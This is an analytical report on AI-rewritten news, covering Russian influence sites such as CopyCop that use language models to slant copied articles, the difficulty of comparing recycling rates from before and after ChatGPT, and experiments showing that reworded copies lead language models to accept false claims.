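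Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced mentions of the source with its own name. It then began rewriting articles with AI, drawing largely on Fox News and Russian state media. Web searches found no matches for the new wording. The researchers could still link many articles to their sources, because both had the same facts, people, quotations and images and appeared on the same day.

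Some articles still contained the model's notes about its instructions. One note described an article as favouring Republicans and Trump and "portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". Before AI, the operators got the slant they wanted by copying sites that already had it, but afterwards they could have the model add it to a mainstream story.

Wack and colleagues compared the two periods using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output was 2.4 times as high after the switch as in the site's busier period before it. To measure the range of subjects, they used software that estimates how much of each article belongs to each of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of those shares. The average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is an average over single articles, so it shows that a typical article mixed more topics, and a site that published 28 articles on 28 different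 subjects would still score close to zero.

The researchers also showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claims, and the difference between the periods was not significant. Readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from. This suggests the operation published more without becoming less convincing. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the articles from the two periods came from different sources. The researchers also did not measure how much the AI versions differed from their originals.

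### The CopyCop network

DCWeekly was linked to a larger network that the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) covers twelve sites that had published over 19,000 articles by March 2024, not counting DCWeekly's. On one site, more than 90 articles still included an instruction to rewrite the text "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration" and in favor of working-class French citizens. All of these articles came from the French outlets La Croix and TV5Monde.

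The 90 articles in which somebody forgot to delete this instruction are about 0.5% of the total. The true share of slanted articles could be far higher, since the instruction may have been deleted from others. DFRLab's *Operation targets French snap elections using AI-generated content* (2024) reports similar rewriting before that summer's French elections, possibly by the same network.

Later reports count websites, which is an even weaker measure of slant. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes more than 300 new sites that year to the network. Of 35 aimed at Americans, 29 had so far published only rewritten news and none of the network's own false stories. Recorded Future thinks the operators were running modified versions of Meta's free Llama 3 model on their own servers, which would let them avoid an AI company's rules.

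Some CopyCop articles didn't have a slanted tone. On one site, a leaked reply from the model described a request to keep all the details of the original and didn't mention politics. Another site ran an "exclusive" about supposed Russian plans for a huge attack on Ukraine, which ended with a note that its tone was "objective and factual". That article might well have received a neutral tone score.

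Many of the articles also had few readers. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* describes 120 sites that the network registered in three days in May 2024. By early June, their AI-written articles had received little or no attention on social media.

There is little evidence of how common slanted AI rewriting is. The known cases come mainly from Russian propaganda, and researchers know the instructions given to the AI only because operators published them by mistake. Sites that rewrite news for advertising money have less reason to change its politics, though they may well change its emphasis to attract clicks. Estimating a rate would require a random sample of rewrites, each paired with its source, and neither Wack and colleagues nor Recorded Future collected one.

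### Slanted editing before AI

The right comparison from before AI would be how newspapers with opposing politics edited the same agency story. Evidence on this is thin too, and the nearest studies mostly concern which stories editors chose. Gieber (1956) studied the desks that handled agency news at 16 afternoon newspapers in Wisconsin, all of which took only AP's service. He found that editors' choices reflected their own biases, their superiors' policies, their idea of the community, and the space and time available. This explains why papers with the same supply might print different news, but the study doesn't measure how far they slanted a story.

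An editor can change an agency story's angle just by shortening it. CJR's *Which AP Will Your Paper Print?* (2004) describes an AP report that many news sites ran when John Edwards became the Democratic candidate for vice-president. The report called him a "rich former trial lawyer and rookie senator" near the top, but its fifth paragraph was kinder. A paper that cut the story after four paragraphs would have printed only the harsher description.

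Newspapers' politics affect what they cover. Scheer's *Newspapers Are Disappointingly Partisan When It Comes to Scandal* summarises a study in The Journal of Politics which found that papers gave more space to scandals in the party they tended not to endorse, even after allowing for their readers' politics. Comparing one article with its source can't detect this difference in the choice of stories.

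The METER collection could supply part of the missing baseline. It pairs Press Association copy with newspaper stories, so comparing them would show which facts each paper kept, dropped and put first.

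## Comparing AI rewriting with the pre-AI baseline

Slant has no baseline yet, but recycling has several, ranging from 19% to 67%. All are for years when hardly anyone used a language model to write news. The lower the baseline someone quotes, the more AI will appear to have made recycling worse.

### The old estimates side by side

The table lists studies that give an overall figure for a period before November 2022. Where the researchers reported the original share, the table gives the remainder.

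| Study | Recycled | Share of what | Where the researchers could find sources | Outlets and year | Rewording caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | 60% | Stories that came wholly or mainly from elsewhere | Agencies, press releases and other media, searched by hand | Five British national dailies, 2006 | Yes, if a coder noticed it |
| Cagé and colleagues | 67% | Text of articles about events that several outlets covered | Earlier articles from 86 outlets and Reuters | French online news, 2013 | No |
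| Boumans and colleagues | 48% | Articles that relied mainly on agency copy | One agency, ANP | Three Dutch newspapers, in print and online, and Nu.nl, 2014 | Light edits only |
| Saridou and colleagues | 56% | Political articles with at least 40% recycled text | Whatever a commercial plagiarism checker found | Ten Greek news sites, 2016 | No |
| Nicholls | 30% | Text of all articles | Four agencies, one press release service and the 20 sites themselves | British and American news sites, 2017 | No |
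| Metales and colleagues | 19% | Articles with a near-copy at another outlet | Other articles in the sample | 6,877 English-language outlets, 2017–2019 | No |

*Reusing the News*, an older study by Yanich and Bagozzi, does not fit into such a table because its unit is a pair of stations, which has no equivalent in the other studies. They compared the broadcasts of 861 American local television stations over three months in the fall of 2019. They counted two stations as duplicating each other only if at least half of their news, excluding sport, weather and commercials, matched exactly. A station that took a third of its news from a sister station would not count.

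### How 19% and 67% can both be right

In the French study, Cagé and colleagues found different rates of copying in the same documents depending on how they measured it. More than 73% of the documents about shared events contained something copied from another outlet, and 67% of the text was copied. When the researchers weighted the text by estimated readership, the copied share fell to between 39% and 55%, because articles with more original text drew more readers.

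Even the figure for text changed between versions of the study. Nicholls cites a 2015 draft as finding that 39% of the text was not original, compared with 67% in the later version. The news was the same, so the difference must come from how the researchers selected or measured the text.

Some studies count the original article along with its copies. Metales and colleagues linked 37,705 articles to a near-copy, and these formed 12,243 groups. If one article in each group were the original, only 25,462 would be copies, or 12.7% of the sample instead of 18.9%. The true figure is probably between the two, because the earliest article in a group was often on a site that was reprinting AP or Canadian Press copy. The British coders would have counted only the stories that took something from elsewhere.

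Researchers can also find only the sources they have collected. Metales and colleagues compared outlets with one another and had no agency archive, so an AP story that only one paper in their sample printed would match nothing. Boumans and colleagues had ANP's copy but didn't look for copy from other agencies. Lewis and colleagues' coders could follow any lead they found, so they could count a press release that only one newspaper had used.

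Changing the mix of outlets can create an apparent trend. Nicholls cites research by Scholten and Ruigrok (2009), who traced about 25% of their sample of Dutch newspaper stories from 2006 to 2008 at least partly to ANP. The 48% for 2014 is nearly double that because it includes websites, where the share was 68%. For printed papers alone, the 2014 share was 23%. Even the 25% and 23% aren't fully comparable, since the first counts articles that used some agency copy and the second counts articles that relied mainly on it.

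The French and Dutch studies also left out material that outlets copy less often, which raised their recycled shares. Nicholls included everything the sites published, which partly explains the lower figure.

A comparison with AI depends most on how each study handled rewording. Only the British coders tried to detect it, and their figure is among the highest. The others measured repeated wording, but journalists often change the wording of what they reuse. An average of the six figures would be meaningless. A new estimate is comparable only with an older one that used the same method on the same kind of outlet, though even those are sometimes not comparable.

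### Two tests that disagree when nothing has changed

Repeating an old method exactly can mislead if the kind of recycling has changed. Suppose that in a hypothetical country, 40 of every 100 news articles were recycled both before and after language models arrived. Before, 30 were near-copies and people had reworded 10. Afterwards, 15 were near-copies, people had reworded 10, and AI had reworded 15.

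A researcher measures both years with the two tests that Metales and colleagues used. Text matching found 92% of lightly edited reprints but no AI rewrites, and the researcher assumes that it also misses the human rewrites here. The entity-novelty test, which the researcher uses only for reworded articles, caught 17% of journalists' rewrites and 91% of one language model's.

| Articles per 100 | Before AI | After AI |
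|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 30 | 15 |
| Rewrites by people | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrites by AI | 0 | 15 |
| **All recycled articles** | **40** | **40** |
| Found by text matching | 27.6 | 13.8 |
| Found by the entity test | 1.7 | 15.4 |
| Found by either test | 29.3 | 29.2 |

Text matching detects half as much recycling as before, while the entity test detects nine times as much. A newspaper could accurately report a sharp fall or a sharp rise, although the total amount of recycling is the same.

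Adding the two results together does not reliably solve the problem. The combined results, 29.3 and 29.2, are almost equal only because the 15 AI rewrites replaced 15 near-copies, and the tests happen to find both kinds about equally well. If near-copies had stayed at 30 and AI had taken over the 10 rewrites that people used to do, the combined result would have risen from 29.3 to 36.7, again with no change in the total.

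Dividing each result by the test's recall works for text matching, where 13.8 ÷ 0.92 gives back the 15 near-copies. It doesn't work for the entity test, because the 15.4 mixes two kinds of article with very different recall. If H is the number of human rewrites and A the number of AI rewrites, the researcher knows only that

0.17 × H + 0.91 × A = 15.35

The true counts, 10 human rewrites and 15 AI rewrites, satisfy this, but so do 0 human and about 17 AI rewrites, or 25 human and 12 AI rewrites. The total could therefore be about 17 or 37, and only separate information about who reworded the articles can determine it.

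The pre-AI count of human rewrites is also uncertain by a factor of nearly three. The 17% comes from only 63 pairs of articles and has a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 29%, so a result of 1.7 could mean anything from 6 to 17 human rewrites in every 100 articles.

False alarms further obscure the trend. The entity test's false alarm rate could be as high as 5%. If it were, and all 60 non-recycled articles resembled an earlier report of the same event, the test would add 3 false matches in each year. Its result would then rise fourfold, from 4.7 to 18.4, instead of ninefold, and nearly two-thirds of the earlier year's matches would be mistakes.

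Measuring how similar articles are in meaning would not avoid the problem. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), apparently another version of the Danish simulation by Johansen and Baumann, compared the meaning of every pair of articles on the same topic and found that adding AI imitations could make the coverage more varied by that measure. A researcher who tracked average similarity from year to year might therefore conclude that outlets were copying each other less, when some had started using AI to imitate the others.

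### Studies that cross November 2022

No published study appears to have used one method to measure recycled news, including reworded stories, both before and after ChatGPT's release. The closest is a yearly series from fög, a media research centre at the University of Zurich. It tracks what the centre calls content concentration, which rises when the same articles appear in several newspapers. The series covers the German-speaking Swiss press from 2017, and its 2023 results cover the first full year after ChatGPT came out.

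Content concentration has risen strongly since 2017 and rose slightly again in 2023. It is lower in regional news than in national and international news because some regional newsrooms have kept part of their autonomy. But the regional figure almost doubled, from 6.8% in 2022 to 12.6% in 2023.

The centre attributes the rise to large publishers, especially TX Group and CH Media, using the same articles in several of their titles. This is a more convincing cause than ChatGPT, which came out five years after the rise began, and sharing within a group needs no AI. The sharing is also licensed, which makes it different from a website taking a rival's story.

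The Swiss series would probably miss AI rewriting even if it became common. If a publisher used a language model to write a separate version of each article for each of its newspapers, they would no longer share articles, and measured content concentration could fall even though the reporting was just as concentrated. fög (2025) lists media concentration among its continuing long-term analyses, so the series should at least show whether the growth in shared articles has stopped.

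Other researchers have applied a single method to articles from before and after ChatGPT's release, but only to measure AI writing. *Machine-Made Media* (2023) tracked AI-written articles on mainstream and misinformation websites up to May 2023 and found a marked increase right after the release on mainstream sites ranked below the million most popular. Ansari and colleagues also covered the years before and after the release. Russell and colleagues found that the share of opinion articles flagged for AI use in three national American newspapers rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. They also followed a group of reporters whose average AI use rose from about zero before 2023 to over 40% in 2025.

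False alarms alone could explain the 0.1% for 2022, so the "25-fold" rise that Russell and colleagues report is better described as a rise of about three percentage points. More importantly, AI writing could only have risen from zero, whether it replaced original reporting, near-copies or human rewriting, so this kind of series can show when AI arrived but not what it replaced.

Two further studies cover several years, but neither includes a period before ChatGPT's release for comparison. Ozdemir classified Turkish articles only from 2023 onwards. Kuntur and colleagues could detect rewording, but their two samples of Slovenian agency news are from October 2023 and February 2025. The first covers the outbreak of the war between Israel and Hamas, and the second was a calmer month. Kuntur and colleagues don't give a separate rate of reuse for each sample, and a difference might have reflected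 the war more than any change in how journalists worked. Adding a sample from, say, February 2022 would be an easy way to start a comparison with the pre-ChatGPT period, if the agency's archive goes back that far.

### What a sound comparison would need

The study would have to cover several years on each side of November 2022. Comparing two points in time isn't enough because recycling was already changing, as the Swiss figures show. Four or five earlier years would show the existing trend, and the study could then test whether the later years depart from it. The years 2020 and 2021 are poor choices because the pandemic dominated the news, which is why Yanich and Bagozzi chose 2019.

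Since no event happens twice, researchers could compare coverage of recurring kinds of event across years, such as annual budgets, school exam results, football finals, interest rate decisions and local council elections. For each event, they should collect everything the chosen outlets published about it, because a random sample of all articles would miss many matching articles. They would also need the agency copy and press releases about the event from every year, collected in the same way. If a source were missing from one year, that year's coverage would look more original than it was.

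Denmark may be the easiest place to compare AI rewriting with the pre-AI baseline. The monitoring company Infomedia archives nearly all the digital articles of 362 mainstream Danish outlets, including news agencies, according to *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*.

The comparison needs two samples of outlets. A fixed group of newspapers that published throughout the period would show whether established newsrooms changed their habits. A new sample of everything available each year would show whether the supply of news changed. Only the second sample would include AI rewriting sites, most of which did not exist before 2022. Researchers should select these sites partly in proportion to traffic, since a few operators run thousands of them. They should also save articles as they appear, since operators may delete them, as Brown Brothers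 Media did.

The researchers could then apply the tests in order:

1. Match text to find near-copies.
2. Run the entity test, or another test that compares names and numbers, on the articles that remain.
3. Run an AI-text detector on the articles that the second step links to a source, to divide human rewrites from AI rewrites.
4. Have people trace the sources of a random sample of all the articles, including those that none of the tests linked.

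In this design, the detector only estimates whether AI or a human reworded an article already linked to a source. In the invented example, a perfect detector would divide the entity test's 15.4 matches into 13.7 AI rewrites and 1.7 human ones. Dividing these by 0.91 and 0.17 gives the true counts of 15 and 10. Real detectors miss some reworded text, so the researchers would have to correct for that too.

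Researchers would need to measure recall separately for near-copies, human rewrites and AI rewrites. For human rewrites, people would have to trace pairs by hand, as the METER researchers did with Press Association copy. Only 63 pairs are available now, and narrowing the 17% to within about three points either way would take roughly 600. For AI rewrites, researchers could generate their own with models commonly used in each year and several kinds of instruction. The 91% is close to a best case, since the test caught only 74% when the model also invented details.

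Recall also depends on how many versions of a story the collection contains. In a later run with groups of ten rewrites, the combined tests linked 98.9% to the right group, because a rewrite that didn't resemble the original closely enough could still match another rewrite. Part of that increase may be artificial, as the researchers had inserted the same claim into every article in a group. But the effect makes sense, and it means that a test might find more recycled articles in 2026 than in 2019 simply because more versions of each story were in circulation. The fourth step protects against this. If people find that the tests missed a fifth of the recycled articles in one year and half in another, the researchers can correct both years' counts.

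Licensed recycling should be counted separately, because most of the older copying was legitimate and the amount is changing for commercial reasons. Researchers could identify much of it from agency credits and a register of newspaper owners. They could put agency copy and sharing within a newspaper group in one category, since both are usually licensed and sometimes hard to tell apart.

Finally, the study should report its results by article, by word and by reader, because rewriting sites can greatly change the results by article while barely affecting those by reader. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles on a set of events, 400 of them recycled, and each gets 10,000 views. Rewriting sites then add 1,000 recycled articles with 100 views each. Suppose also that the newspaper articles average 600 words and the rewrites 450, since the AI rewrites in one of the tests kept about 75% of the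 original length.

| Recycled share | Newspapers only | With rewriting sites |
|---|---|---|
| By article | 40% | 70% |
| By word | 40% | 66% |
| By view | 40% | 41% |

Views are the hardest of the three to measure. Cagé and colleagues had daily audience figures for websites but not for individual articles, so they estimated an article's views from how often people shared it on Facebook and Twitter. They checked the relation between shares and views against five months of data from Le Monde. Depending on the assumptions, original text made up between 45.4% and 61.4% of what people read, which is a wide range. Social media shares would probably be an even poorer guide to views for sites that rely on Google Discover.

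### What can be compared now

The difference between the near-duplicate rates in two existing studies is no evidence that near-copying has declined. The near-duplicates that Russell and colleagues found in summer 2025 made up 8.9% of their newspaper articles, less than half the 18.9% that Metales and colleagues found for 2017 to 2019. This difference resembles the fall in text matching in the invented example, but the two teams used different similarity measures on different outlets. Russell and colleagues also collected only some of each paper's articles, so they would have missed many matches.

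The number of AI content farms also can't be meaningfully compared with the share of recycled stories in an old study, because websites and stories are different units. The difference between the 52% that Kuntur and colleagues found at the Slovenian agency and the British 60% doesn't show a trend either.

Comparisons within a single study are much safer than comparisons between studies. Existing data are good enough to show that websites in the Netherlands used more agency copy than printed newspapers before AI, that article sharing among Swiss newspapers grew both before and after ChatGPT, and that AI writing has spread through American newspapers from close to zero.

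The studies can be compared roughly by setting a high estimate of AI rewriting against a low estimate of near-copying. If every American newspaper article flagged as using AI in summer 2025 had been a rewrite of someone else's story, which is certainly an overestimate, rewrites would have made up 9.1% of articles, or about 11% if the detector missed a fifth of the articles that used AI. Near-copies made up at least 12.7% of articles from 2017 to 2019, even after excluding one possible original from each group. AI rewriting in newspapers in 2025 was therefore probably less common than ordinary near-copying was before ChatGPT. The margin is small, the outlets differ, and the comparison leaves out the rewriting sites.

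That comparison no longer works for the end of 2026. In Desai and colleagues' small November sample, the detector labelled 18.8% of articles as AI-written. If the rate is similar across the American press, the upper bound on AI rewriting is now above the old lower bound for near-copies, and the true rate of AI rewriting could be on either side of that lower bound.

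## Whether AI rewriting differs in kind from older recycling

Even an exact count of AI rewrites would not show whether they are a new practice or a cheaper form of an old one. Most scholars who have written about AI and journalism see some of both, so they disagree mainly about which changes matter.

### The case for continuity

Rewriting other outlets' stories is much older than computers. Kennedy (2026) writes in *A nonprofit news outlet in Chicago’s suburbs sues an AI competitor* that the practice "goes back decades, even centuries".

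The economic pressure behind AI rewriting is old too. In 2008, Davies blamed it for churnalism. Dodds, Zamith and Lewis (2025), in *The AI turn in journalism*, describe three decades in which journalists had to produce more news for more platforms with less money. They compare this to a hamster wheel, which they expect AI to speed up for some journalists. They think the spread of AI partly continues earlier changes, such as the use of software to measure audiences and recommend articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the News* also questions whether AI will free reporters to do better work, since new demands are just as likely to fill any time it saves.

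Peña-Fernández, Meso-Ayerdi and colleagues (2023), in *Without journalists, there is no journalism*, date automated writing back at least four decades, though on a limited scale, and consider generative AI a further step. In the 2010s, news organisations used programs that put company earnings and sports results into ready-made templates, according to Mattis and de Vreese (2025), in *Breaking the News*. Because those programs worked from data rather than another outlet's article, they are a much weaker precedent for AI rewriting than article spinners, which swapped words for synonyms.

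Journalists were also good at hiding their sources. Nicholls found that they had reworded some stories so heavily that copying was hard to distinguish from coincidence. The entity-novelty test caught most AI rewrites but few of the journalists' rewrites. If AI is asked to keep every name and number, its rewrites may be easier to trace than human ones.

### The case for a difference

Dodds and colleagues also give many of the arguments for a difference, and call the arrival of generative AI a possible "breaking point" for journalism. Almost anyone, including profiteers and propagandists who have never employed a reporter, can now mass-produce text that looks competent. The results include junk and unauthorised versions of other people's work, which earn advertising money and crowd out better information. AI can also summarise the news, so that readers never see what the journalist wrote.

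Their essay is an argument and contains little measurement of its own. They cite a survey in which 73.8% of journalists and media workers said that they or their organisations had used generative AI, but this only shows how widely the technology has spread. Someone could also accept that AI is transforming journalism as a whole and still think that rewording a story with AI is no different in kind from older recycling.

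Mattis and de Vreese reviewed 127 publications and concluded that generative AI could change journalism's norms more deeply than earlier technology did. They cite research that describes it as a "central driver of institutional change" because it takes over some of the writing and editorial decisions. They also cite a study in which journalists published ChatGPT's articles after very minor edits, much as the section editor in the Cardiff study pasted in agency stories and changed them a bit. The review is mainly about newsrooms and their readers, so it offers little evidence about rewriting sites that have no newsroom.

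For those sites, the main difference is whether the publisher pays for the reporting. A newspaper that prints agency copy helps pay the agency's reporters, but a site that rewords the same story without a licence pays them nothing and may compete with them for readers.

The low cost of each extra version also changes which stories are worth copying. Suppose a web page earns half a cent per view, and a journalist's rewrite takes 15 minutes and costs $5. The page needs 1,000 views to cover its cost. If a model does the job for one cent, two views are enough. On these invented figures, a story that interests only 200 people is worth copying with AI but was not before. Small local outlets, whose stories once had too few readers to attract copyists, therefore have the most to lose. The low cost also lets an operator produce a separate version, with its own slant, for each audience.

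Rubin's *A proliferation of AI-assisted local news sites runs the gamut* describes sites ranging from ethical aggregators to those that scrape other outlets' content. An aggregator that credits and links to its sources is more like an old-fashioned news digest than like a site that invents reporters.

### Five differences that researchers could measure

Payment clearly distinguishes AI rewriting sites from newspapers that used agency copy. Nearly all the genuine near-copies that Metales and colleagues labelled came from an agency, a sister paper, a syndication deal or a press release, while the rewriting sites that reporters have exposed mostly had no such arrangement. But the closest older equivalent to AI rewriting is a journalist rewording a rival's story without permission, and nobody has measured how common that was. Credit is a weaker distinction, because French outlets rarely credited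 the rivals they copied either.

Surround Sound Media, which uses AI to produce about 175 local news outlets, says that journalists check the drafts against source material and decide what to publish. Outsiders can't confirm this by reading the articles. The chief executive of Nota gave a similar assurance before one of the company's editors admitted putting other outlets' articles through AI tools. The evidence on checking in older recycled journalism is also weak, because the Cardiff coders had only the published text to judge from. A fairer comparison would be to take random samples of both kinds of article and ask the people named in them whether a journalist had contacted them.

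Median entity novelty, a measure of new information, was 0.21 for phi4's rewrites and 0.57 for articles by journalists who had used the same source. This comparison favors journalists, because Metales and colleagues built the second set from pairs with little wording in common, which excluded near-copies as well as reprints, which add nothing new. In the information it adds, an AI rewrite is therefore closer to a reprinted agency story than to a journalist's careful rewrite, although its wording makes it look like the latter.

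Older copying often passed on mistakes already in the source, such as PA's wrong tax year. Language models can add new ones, as in the story about the wrong Enfield. Russell and colleagues found false claims far more often in AI-labelled newspaper articles than in others, but those were articles of all kinds, not rewrites checked against their sources. No study appears to have compared the errors that journalists and models add to the same stories. Researchers could do this fairly easily by giving both the same agency copy, then having people who don't know who wrote each version list the claims that the copy doesn't support.

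**Versions per story.** In the sample from 2017 to 2019, 62% of the groups of near-copies had only two outlets, though the sample missed many copies. In France, an average of six outlets used each copied piece of agency text. These outlets printed much the same words, whereas an AI operator can give every site a different wording. Nobody has counted how many versions of a typical story now exist.

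Of the five, only new information has been measured in a similar way for people and machines, and on that measure AI rewriting resembles the older recycling that added the least. Payment and the number of versions provide a stronger argument for a difference in kind, but the evidence on both is mostly individual cases.

### What copying did to original reporting

Copying can make original reporting unprofitable if readers are just as happy with the copy. Only about a third of the French text was original. Cagé and colleagues calculated that if readers had ignored originality, the outlets that produced the original part would have received about a third of the audience and, since advertisers pay for audiences, about a third of the income.

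Readers favoured original articles. The researchers compared articles about the same event, allowing for differences between outlets and between days, so that a newspaper's general popularity could not explain the result. An article that was 75% original typically had 40% more shares on Facebook and 17% more on Twitter than one that was 25% original. After converting shares into estimated views, the researchers estimated that it had 45% more readers. Original text made up 32.5% of what the outlets published but between 45.4% and 61.4% of what people read.

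One likely reason is that copies were incomplete. When an outlet copied an article, it reproduced only 9.4% of the text on average. Most people also read several news sites, so they could switch to the better version. Outlets with more competition gained more from originality, which fits this explanation. The benefit was smaller for outlets that rivals copied more, so the protection was only partial. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the extra readers had compared sites themselves and how many had followed links that friends shared.

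These results don't prove that readers rewarded original reporting. Articles with more original text may also have been better in ways the researchers couldn't measure. More importantly, their software counted any new wording as original, so an article that completely reworded a rival's scoop would have scored 100%. Some of the extra readers may therefore have gone to well-reworded stories rather than original reporting.

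### Whether originality still pays

AI rewriting weakens both of the likely reasons for this protection. Phi4's rewrites kept about 75% of the original's length, so a reader who has read one has much less reason to look for the source. If the site gives no credit, the reader may not know a source exists.

Search engines could protect original work by ranking it higher. The marketing agency Graphite found that only 14% of the articles ranked in Google search were AI-generated, although AI produced about half of new articles, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). People had written 82% of the articles that the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity retrieved. If there were equal numbers of AI and human articles, the Google figure would mean that a human-written article was about six times as likely to rank. But search results also include older pages, which are mostly human-written,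 and this could explain part of the gap. The figures also cover AI text in general, not rewrites specifically.

Google's protection can also fail, as Brown Brothers Media's success in Google News showed. Publishers can't count on readers to reject machine-written news either. South Shore News, which uses AI to write up public meetings near Boston, had 350 paying subscribers by June 2026, according to a Boston Globe report quoted by Kennedy. Its articles aren't rewrites of rivals' stories, but the subscriptions show that some people will pay for AI-written news that tells them something they want to know.

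Publishers seem to be moving towards work that is harder to copy. In a 2026 survey by Digiday and Braze, 90 publishers reported emphasising member newsletters, their own research and data, podcasts and personalised content. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026), an economic model of how publishers respond to AI tools that summarise their work, predicts this kind of shift from a broad audience to a core of committed readers. The survey is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it, since publishers had other reasons to seek subscribers. If the prediction is right, original reporting could survive but reach fewer people.

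Dodds and colleagues expect publishers to lose more from the fall in search traffic than they gain by licensing articles to AI companies. Their forecast concerns AI summaries more than rewriting sites. Nobody appears to have repeated the French study with articles published since ChatGPT's release, so there is no current estimate of what originality is worth.

### How one source can look like several

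Rewording also affects how much readers can trust a claim that appears in several places. Suppose one news report in ten is wrong. If three reporters work separately, all three will be wrong in about one case in 1,000. If the three articles are rewrites of one report, all three will be wrong in one case in ten. Readers who mistake the rewrites for separate reports will underestimate the risk that all three are wrong by a factor of 100.

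Wording is one of the few clues to whether articles share a source or were reported independently. Three identical articles almost certainly have a common source, while three differently worded ones could come from three reporters. This clue was never reliable, because journalists reworded agency copy, and AI weakens it further by making rewording easier.

Metales and colleagues tested whether language models make this mistake. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, along with short reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows the share they accepted after reading reports.

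| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

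Three reprints that contained no new evidence raised phi4's acceptance of claims from 21% to 90%. When the researchers also allowed it to answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the claims after one report but only 4% after three copies, so the copies had moved its answers from "unsure" to acceptance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 61 of the 80 claims when the three reports were identical and all 80 when their wording differed, so rewording removed the repetition that had lowered its acceptance rate. Three other models did not show this effect. Llama 3.2 accepted fewer claims when the wording differed, the change for phi4 was not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted every claim when the reports were identical.

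When the three identical reports carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 95% and 97% when the wording differed. The researchers suggest that the same text from three rival organisations may seem suspicious.

Telling a model that reports share a source helped only some of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim when given the one-source note, but it also rejected true claims about invented people. It had accepted 64% of the false claims based on a single report, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as a reason to count three reports as one.

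Removing copies before the model sees them worked better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real articles and their AI rewrites, and phi4 accepted 67% of the false ones. Text matching linked none of the rewrites, so it made no difference. When the researchers added the entity-novelty test and showed phi4 only one report from each linked group, acceptance of false claims fell to 14%, or to 34% if the rewrites included invented details. Acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

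Invented claims isolate the effect of repetition, but they also remove most of what a reader would normally use to judge a story. When false claims contradicted facts phi4 had already learned, three copies raised its acceptance rate only from 7% to 24%. Breaking news is probably closer to the invented case, because nobody has prior knowledge of an event that has just happened. But real articles have context, quotations and outlets with reputations, while these tests used single sentences. The models were small or have since been replaced by newer versions, and no human readers took part. The percentages therefore can't predict how often the public, or a working fact-checking system, would accept false claims.

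### Why copyright protects wording but not facts

Copyright protects the way a writer expresses information, not the information itself. A reporter writes the sentences about a council vote but doesn't create the vote. If the first reporter to learn of it owned the fact, no other newspaper could report it without permission. The rule lets journalists follow up on each other's stories, but it also gives some protection to a site that only rewords them.

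The law therefore gives little reason to treat AI rewriting as different in kind from older recycling. A copyright claim gets weaker as the wording changes more, whether a person or a model makes the changes.

A lawsuit filed in November 2026 may test these limits. The Record North Shore, a nonprofit news outlet that covers eight communities near Chicago with four full-time staff, is suing Surround Sound Media in a US federal court. It alleges that the company's North Shore Weekly "systematically and improperly republished" its reporting and photographs. It is asking the court to order the company to stop and to remove the material, and to award damages of up to $25,000 per incident. The company declined to comment on the suit, which is still at an early stage.

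Kennedy thinks there may not be much the Record can do if North Shore Weekly only rewrote its stories. Word-for-word copying would give it a stronger case, and a claim over republished photographs would be easier still. Because the suit includes photographs, the Record could win without the court deciding whether an AI rewrite of a news story infringes copyright.
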